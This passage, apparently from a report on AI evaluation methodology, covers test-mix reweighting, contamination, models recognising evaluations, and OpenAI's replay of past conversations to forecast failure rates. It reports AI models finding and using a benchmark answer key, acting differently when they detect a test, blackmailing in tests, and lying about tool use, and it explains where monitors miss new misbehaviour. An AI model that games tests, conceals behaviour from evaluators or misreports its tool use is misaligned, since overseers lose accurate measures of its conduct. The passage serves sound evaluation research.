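If a tenth of real conversations are about cancelling a contract and the test has no such questions, the weight for cancellation questions would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. Suppose the success rate on the other 90% of conversations is 84.75%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 76.3%, if the candidate fails every cancellation request, to 86.3%, if it fails none. More billing, account and technical questions would not narrow this range. Fifty questions about cancellations would narrow it from 10 points to less than 3, even with one answer to each.

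The omission is easy to overlook because a program can still compute a weighted average from the test items. One way to catch it is to check whether the weights average 1. Here they would average 0.9, because a tenth of the traffic has no matching test item. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning.

### A bound on the effect of any shift

Sometimes the evaluator knows roughly how far the mix might move but not how the model does on each kind of input. A general bound then applies, as long as the model's chance of success on each input stays the same:

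|r_use − r_test| ≤ TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_g − q_g|.

TV, the total variation distance, is the share of one mix that would have to change to turn it into the other. For the assistant's two mixes, it is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30. In the worst case, every conversation in that 30% changes from a success to a failure. Under the bound, the success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, although it actually falls by 5.25 points.

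The bound is loose because it allows for a model that always succeeds on the questions that became rarer and always fails on the ones that replaced them. If the evaluator knows that success rates differ by at most 17.5 points between categories, the bound tightens to 0.30 × 17.5 = 5.25 points. This equals the actual fall because all of the lost share moved from the best category to the worst. Anyone who knows the rates and both mixes can calculate the change by reweighting, so the tighter bound is mainly useful for planning. For example, if the company expects the mix to move by no more than 0.10, the success rate should change by at most 1.75 points.

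The general bound is useless for serious failures. The test of 10,000 conversations found none, which gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, but adding 0.30 raises that bound to about 30%. The 0.30 is also only the distance between categories, and the distance between the full sets of inputs is at least as large. If every test question were one tidy sentence and no customer wrote that way, the full distance would be 1 and the bound would not rule out any failure rate.

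### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Safety tests usually contain inputs that someone selected or wrote to cause failures. In the comparison with the current model, the candidate refused 192 of 200 requests for another customer's personal details, a failure rate of 4%. If one in 10,000 of the 1,000,000 monthly conversations contains such a request, the company should expect about four disclosures a month. Applying the 4% rate to every conversation would wrongly predict 40,000. The company needs its own records to estimate how often people make these requests, and people may make them more often once they learn that they sometimes succeed.

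Hard questions can also exaggerate a new model's improvement if the evaluator chose them because the current model got them wrong. Suppose the current model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, and the evaluator keeps the ones it missed on a single attempt. A new model of the same ability would get about half of them right, which would look like a large improvement over the current model's score of zero. If the evaluator ran both models afresh on those questions, their scores would be about the same.

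Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues describe which conclusions still hold when test conditions differ from real use. A failure under pressure shows that the model can fail in that way, but the failure rate in the test does not predict the rate in use. If the test makes the failure more likely than it is in use, the test can also support an upper bound on the rate in use. But a set of attacks includes only those its writers thought of, so real users may find worse ones.

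### What public benchmarks cover

Missing categories are a severe problem when an evaluator relies on public benchmarks to assess risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and TruthfulQA, with the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which capabilities and tendencies each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

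| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested hallucination and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. A question could count under more than one heading. No question tested whether a model colludes or comes into conflict with other AI systems.

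The large question counts are less informative than the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions are from MMLU, where the study counts any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even if the model lacks the knowledge. The study counts 115,700 MMLU questions, about eight times the 14,042 in MMLU's test set, so it seems to include the benchmark's practice and training questions. Prandi and colleagues consider TruthfulQA's 790 questions a far better test of hallucination, but point out that the benchmark's adversarial design may not reflect ordinary conversations.

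Developers also run tests outside this collection. For example, according to the study, OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The finding therefore applies only to these six benchmarks and does not show that developers leave the risks untested. Still, no reweighting of the 194,955 questions could produce an estimate of how often a model evades human oversight.

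### Contamination

A model that saw a test question in training may get it right from memory, which won't help it with a customer's new question. If a share c of the questions is contaminated and the model gets all of those right, its score is

s = c + (1 − c)r,

where r is its success rate on new questions of the same kind. If the candidate had seen 100 of the 1,000 questions, its 90.0% would correspond to a true rate of 88.9%. Its 1.5-point lead over a current model that had seen none of them would shrink to 0.4 points. The evaluator rarely knows c, however, and models don't always remember what they have seen.

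In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems properly but failed those 82 tests would score about 84%, so a higher score could mean that it had memorised the solutions the tests expect. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so correcting for one fault would leave the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September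 2026.

A model can also find the answers during the test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. The researchers distinguish this from contamination because the answers did not have to leak into the training data. Writing new questions would not prevent it if the model could also find the new answers.

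The company's private questions are less likely than a public benchmark's to be in the candidate's training data, but some may be there if the supplier or the company trained it on old customer conversations. Using test conversations from after the training data ends avoids most of this problem. The evaluator should also make sure that the assistant's search tool can't open the folder with the marking guide.

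### Recognising a test

The BrowseComp case involved evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Reweighting and the total variation bound both assume that a model gives the same distribution of answers to a given input in a test as in use. If a model answers differently when it recognises a test, even a perfectly representative set of questions gives the wrong rate.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues define the gap for a task x as

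ED(x) = P_T(x) − P_D(x),

where P_T is the expected score in test-like conditions and P_D is the expected score in conditions like real use. They call it the evaluation differential. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, comfortably below a limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is 25%.

The paper also proves that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Suppose half the runs in an evaluation look like tests and half look like real use. A model that always behaves well in the first half and never in the second averages 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. Telling the two models apart requires comparing their scores on each half. The paper does not claim that models are aware in a philosophical sense, since a difference in behavior matters whatever causes it.

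*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were evaluations. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

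*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this test with 746 transcripts and 12 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. The choice of questions about the transcripts affected the results, and the original five understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. Every model also rated conversations as more like real use when a Claude model had written the replies. Differences in which model had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores on real conversations.

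These experiments measure what a model can recognise when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly. Their real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues instead looked for signs of recognition inside 15 models and found that the internal signal grew steadily with model size.

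A model's internal activity can distinguish tests from real use even when its answers don't mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In all six, internal activity distinguished benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Each model also answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in the text. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Part of that signal may reflect differences in style between benchmarks and chats, but searching a candidate model's answers for the word "test" would be a poor way to detect it.

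### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition of a test affects the estimate only if it changes how the model behaves. The model may act more safely because it believes someone is checking. It may also behave worse in a simulation, as Li and colleagues point out, because it recognises that its actions there have no consequences.

Some experiments have altered models' recognition that they are being tested and measured how their behaviour changes. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues report that in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert actions, while adding such reasoning reduced them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar result from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet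 4.5, in which the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* also reports significant effects on safety behaviour in open models, though these varied between models.

One weakness of such experiments is that the suppressed internal features may do more than represent "this is a test". In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that were most distinctive when a model wrote about being tested. They fixed the activity of 5,000 of these neurons at its average level in the rest of the model's reasoning. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

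Turning down these neurons also made one of the models, QwQ-32B, refuse fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even among answers that had never mentioned a test, and the written remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, they recovered about half of the lost refusals while mentions of tests stayed rare, so the same neurons contribute to both behaviours. If a model behaves worse after an experimenter turns down its "awareness" of tests, this may be partly because the change also weakened refusal directly. The result shows that the written remarks have little effect on refusals in this model, but it doesn't rule out an effect of recognising a test without mentioning it.

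A simpler method is to compare answers that mention a test with answers that don't. The UK AI Security Institute did this with the open model Kimi K2.5 and found similar rates of blackmail in both groups, which suggests a small effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against drawing causal conclusions from such comparisons, in either direction. Answers that mention a test may differ from the others in ways that also affect refusal. For example, an obviously staged request could prompt both a remark about tests and a refusal. The effect probably varies by model and behaviour, and none of these experiments gives a correction the company could apply to its own test.

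The company can still calculate how much test recognition could change its estimate. Suppose the candidate never fails seriously in a conversation it recognises as a test, so that only the unrecognised conversations count as evidence. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations, according to Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues. If the candidate recognised 26% of the 10,000 clean test conversations, the upper bound on serious failures would rise from 3 in 10,000 to about 4. If it recognised 90% of them, the bound would be 30 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures a month.

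Evaluation awareness can be high enough to make a test uninformative. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much of it in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Awareness can also change during development. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk compared an early and a late checkpoint from one training run and found that the rate of awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6%. Testing an early checkpoint therefore doesn't establish how aware the release version will be.

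The evaluator can make the test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, and that removing system-prompt instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it. Using real conversations as test inputs should also help because they are plausible, and OpenAI has measured how well this works. The evaluator can also send the same requests in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the results with the paired method. A difference would show that the signs affect behaviour, but finding none would be weaker evidence that they don't, because the candidate may have recognised both versions as tests.

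### The model and the product

Customers use a product that contains the model, along with a system prompt, a search tool, a memory of earlier messages and perhaps a filter on the replies. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as

B = f(M, S, C),

where the behaviour B depends on the model M, the surrounding software S, and the context C, which includes the users and the staff who oversee the system. They give the example of two medical assistants built on one model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can tell these two products apart.

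Retrieval is likely to cause trouble for the company's assistant. Suppose the test supplied the correct policy page with every question, and the candidate answered 90% correctly. In the product, a search tool has to find the page. If the tool succeeds nine times in ten, and the candidate answers 30% of questions correctly without the page, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The drop from 90% to 84% would add 60,000 failures a month, and a better model might not prevent many of them.

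A product can also be safer than its model. If a filter blocks 80% of the replies that contain another customer's details, only 20% of those replies reach users. The filter may block good replies too, which would lower the success rate on ordinary requests.

The surrounding software suits some models better than others, as Hardy and colleagues found with agents, so the company can't measure its effect once and apply the result to every new model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues tested three models with four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Two trained raters scored how well each reply helped the user check it, from 0 to 2. Instructions that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42, its score as a plain chatbot, to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. With about 15 transcripts for each combination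 of model and instructions, the study could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o, but the difference between the two models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

The company should therefore run the 1,000 questions through an isolated copy of the complete product, with the same tools, filters and limits that customers will have. If the product scores lower than the model alone, the company can use logs of what the search tool returned to see how much of the loss comes from retrieval. The result applies to the product as configured on release day, so later changes to any part of it need their own checks.

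## Forecasting failure rates by replaying past conversations

A company that already runs an assistant gets many realistic test inputs from its customers every day. An evaluator can take last month's conversations, delete the current model's replies and have the candidate model answer instead. The test then has the same topics, wording and mix of easy and hard requests as the customers' conversations. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

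Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on OpenAI's own releases by comparing its forecasts with the released models' failure rates in real conversations. Their results show how well a sample of conversations from before a release can predict failure rates after it.

### The five steps

Suppose that model Y is in use and model X is the candidate.

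1. The evaluator draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deletes everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the evaluator's list.
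4. The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each category and counts the failures. The share of replies in category c is the forecast, r_c(X → Y).
5. After release, the evaluator applies the same graders to real conversations with X. This gives the realized rate, r_c(X), to compare with the forecast.

In this notation, the arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supplied the prefix.

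Both rates are shares of replies, but the customer-service company counts conversations. If 20 replies in 100,000 had a certain failure and each conversation had four replies, a month of 1,000,000 conversations would contain about 800 such failures.

Only the last reply in each simulated conversation comes from the candidate. Suppose the candidate tends to misread delivery dates and then insist it is right when the customer objects. The replay could show the misreading but not the insistence, because no past customer objected to that mistake. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

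### Data, baselines and scoring

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concerned misalignment or evaluation awareness, such as misstating what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies.

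The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, corporate accounts, other companies' software and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If someone opens a temporary chat before asking about something sensitive, that conversation is missing from both the forecast and the outcome, so agreement between the two doesn't show how accurate the forecast is for such chats.

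Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation predicts failure rates better than the assumption that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model.
- It predicts them better than Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. This comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

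The Challenging Prompts scores had to be converted into forecasts of real failure rates, because OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of a later model, GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of the challenging prompts. Replaying ordinary conversations gave an estimate of 0.056%, about 300 times lower. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between the scores and the real failure rates of three earlier models, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. A line fitted to three points is a weak forecasting tool, so the simulation's more accurate rate forecasts are not very strong evidence in its favor.

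To test the first two hypotheses, they scored a forecast p against K failures in N real replies by

−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N.

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The score depends most on common failures, because K is larger for them. For other comparisons, the researchers used the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so if the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two.

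### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were tested on unseen outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The two-week measurement period in March was over by then, but no one on the team looked at the results until 21 April.

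After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been, and the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage.

| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat unchanged rates | p-value | Categories where it beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
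|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values are for the average score, not the number of categories won. The forecasts actually made before the release were not significantly better than either baseline. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts has a p-value below 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

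### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three models). The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The table shows where the two approaches differ.

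| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this failure would become six times rarer than it was with GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common. Assuming no change would have been wrong by at most a factor of 5.6 in any category.

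Overall, the simulation did not predict failure rates better than assuming they would stay unchanged (p = 0.66), but that result depends heavily on a few common failures. Excluding fabricated facts would give the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would make its average much worse. Twenty categories are too few to settle which approach is better.

The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fairly constant bias, which matters most when there is little change to predict. Better accuracy on large changes is useful for a release decision, where they are the main concern. But the company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change most, so it can't use the simulation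 for those categories and last month's rates for the rest.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because every model had scored zero failures on extremism. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Each method was right in seven of the nine GPT-5.4 cases.

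For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in 12 categories and too high in seven. Underestimates are again the more dangerous kind of error.

The same grader labels the simulated replies and those from actual use, so its mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader catches every failure but also flags 10 good replies in every 100,000. If the simulation contains 1 real failure per 100,000 replies and actual use contains 5, the grader flags 11 and 15. The forecast is too low by a factor of 5, but the measured error is a factor of about 1.4. The graders for misalignment also read the model's written reasoning, so they could miss deception that a model kept out of that reasoning, both before and after release.

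### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' messages change, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. For each category, the ratio of forecast to outcome is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ].

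The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, because both of its rates use the same model and simulated environment. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, because both of its rates use the same model and source of messages, and differ only in whether they come from replay or real use. The two errors can offset each other, so a forecast could be correct by luck if, for example, old prefixes doubled it and the simulated environment halved it.

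Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment rather than from changes in what users ask. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, which should improve later forecasts, but the study doesn't include a test of the fix on a new release.

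The customer-service company can run part of this check before it releases anything. It has the current model answer its past conversations again and compares the failure rate with the one in its records. Suppose 50 replies in 100,000 in the records promised a refund that no one had issued, but the replay finds only 20 in 100,000. The replay evidently misses something that causes this failure, such as time-outs in the refund tool. If the candidate's forecast is 12, the company could multiply it by 2.5 and plan for 30. This correction assumes that the replay understates both models' failures by the same factor, which may not be true if the candidate handles time-outs differently.

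The finding that old prefixes mattered less comes from successive models in one product, released months apart. The researchers caution against assuming that it holds when a model gains a major new ability. If the candidate is the first version that can cancel a contract, last month's conversations contain few cancellation requests that an assistant could act on, and customers who knew it couldn't help may not have asked. Replaying those conversations would not show how the candidate behaves when customers start asking it to cancel contracts.

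For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments rather than from users. The researchers had drawn prefixes from long periods, partly to guard against seasonal effects, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. A company that reports one forecast for the next month should expect some weeks to differ noticeably from it even if the average is right.

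### Failures that no one listed

The audit in the third step is meant to find failures that the evaluator did not think to measure. Over the period, Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. Their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. They regard this as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

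For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of failure. The threshold of 0.003% comes from a calculation similar to the bound for a clean test. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A failure that occurred in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for ten kinds raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. A simple bound of 3/n would be about seven times lower, but it applies to a failure that the grader can already detect.

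The assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times is hard to verify. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a test of a similar assumption about OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took transcripts rated 3 and removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of them at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. A new kind of misbehaviour could therefore raise some suspicion and still not reach a human reviewer.

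OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At four replies per conversation, a failure at that rate would happen about 20 times a month in the company's assistant. For rarer failures, OpenAI recommends adversarial tests and targeted analysis, and Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future extension.

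### Whether a model can tell the replay from real use

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure, in three ways, whether real messages keep a model from recognising a test. A separate copy of the model read each complete conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and another searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring the model.

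| Source of conversations | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
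| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two of OpenAI's private tests gave similar results in the first column, 98.9% and 99.5%. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a particular file. When it wrongly labelled real conversations as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

All three rates were slightly lower in the simulation than in real use, which is odd if a replay is at best a good imitation. A reply under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers an explanation. Tools that fail or files that change unexpectedly can make a model wonder whether it is in a test, and this may happen more often in real use. The replay may look less suspicious because it leaves out some of these problems, which may also be what provokes bad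 behaviour.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A candidate has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The EvalDetectBench results make such a cue plausible.

### Simulating tools

The evaluator can't let the candidate use the real refund tool during a replay, but disconnecting the tool would put the candidate in a situation it wouldn't face with a real customer. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate each tool's response.

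They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, and GPT-5.4 also played the part of the tools. The tool simulator had four sources of information:

- the original session, so that a repeated request could get the original answer, including any error message
- a copy of the software project as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
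- a database of tool requests and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the tool simulator had none of this information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four sources, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds while also strengthening the judge, so the result shows only that this judge could no longer find a difference. Another judge, or the candidate itself, might still notice one.

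More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars". The customer-service company could copy the approach by saving a snapshot of its order database at the time of each conversation and giving it to the tool simulator. It would need the snapshots because a parcel that was missing during the conversation may be listed as delivered in the current database.

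### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

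Forecasts made from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is not reliable enough to decide a close comparison. The forecasts are still useful to outsiders, who usually don't know the previous model's real failure rates and so can't use those rates as a forecast for the new one.

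Outsiders also can't see the full reasoning of most commercial models. When the researchers hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. All these results come from OpenAI's models and users. Because WildChat came from an early version of ChatGPT, it may represent other developers' users less well.

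All of the study's authors work at OpenAI, and no one else can repeat the main comparison without the company's conversation records. The advance registration and published corrections make the results more credible than those in an ordinary company report, but an outside auditor with access to those records could test more, such as whether human readers agree with the grader.

### Forecasts in published system cards

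OpenAI has used replayed conversations in the system cards of models after GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 gives rates for disallowed content, including the 0.056% for harassment, and OpenAI warns of "sometimes significant biases". The company expects real users to see fewer failures than these rates imply, because other safeguards act on the model's output. The card also shows GPT-5.4's real and replayed rates side by side, so readers can judge the replay's error. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had caused false alarms, which might affect the two models differently.

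For coding agents, some prefixes came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.5. These partly make up for the lack of past conversations with a new model, because the employees had begun to adapt their requests to GPT-5.5. In the replay, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though almost always at low severity.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Biases that affect both models equally cancel out because the conditions were the same, but the comparison doesn't show how many failures to expect in use. In a separate overview, OpenAI says it now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misalignment. Those records could in principle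 provide an actual failure rate to compare with a forecast, if OpenAI graded both in the same way.

### Simulated customers at Nubank

Evaluators can also simulate the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. It uses Snowglobe, a program from Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's authors work. Snowglobe generates customers, each with a problem and a manner of speaking, who talk with the agent over several turns. It also generates consistent results for the agent's tools. Unlike the people in a replay, these customers react to what the agent tells them.

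The researchers compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handles bank card delivery. They had 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version, and a language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure.

| Version | Average failure rate in real use | Average failure rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
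| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.74. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the other two. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. The simulation also exaggerated the differences, putting versions 2 and 4 about 25 points apart when the real gap was 14. A simpler simulator, which just prompted a language model to act as a customer, wrongly ranked version 4 as the worst.

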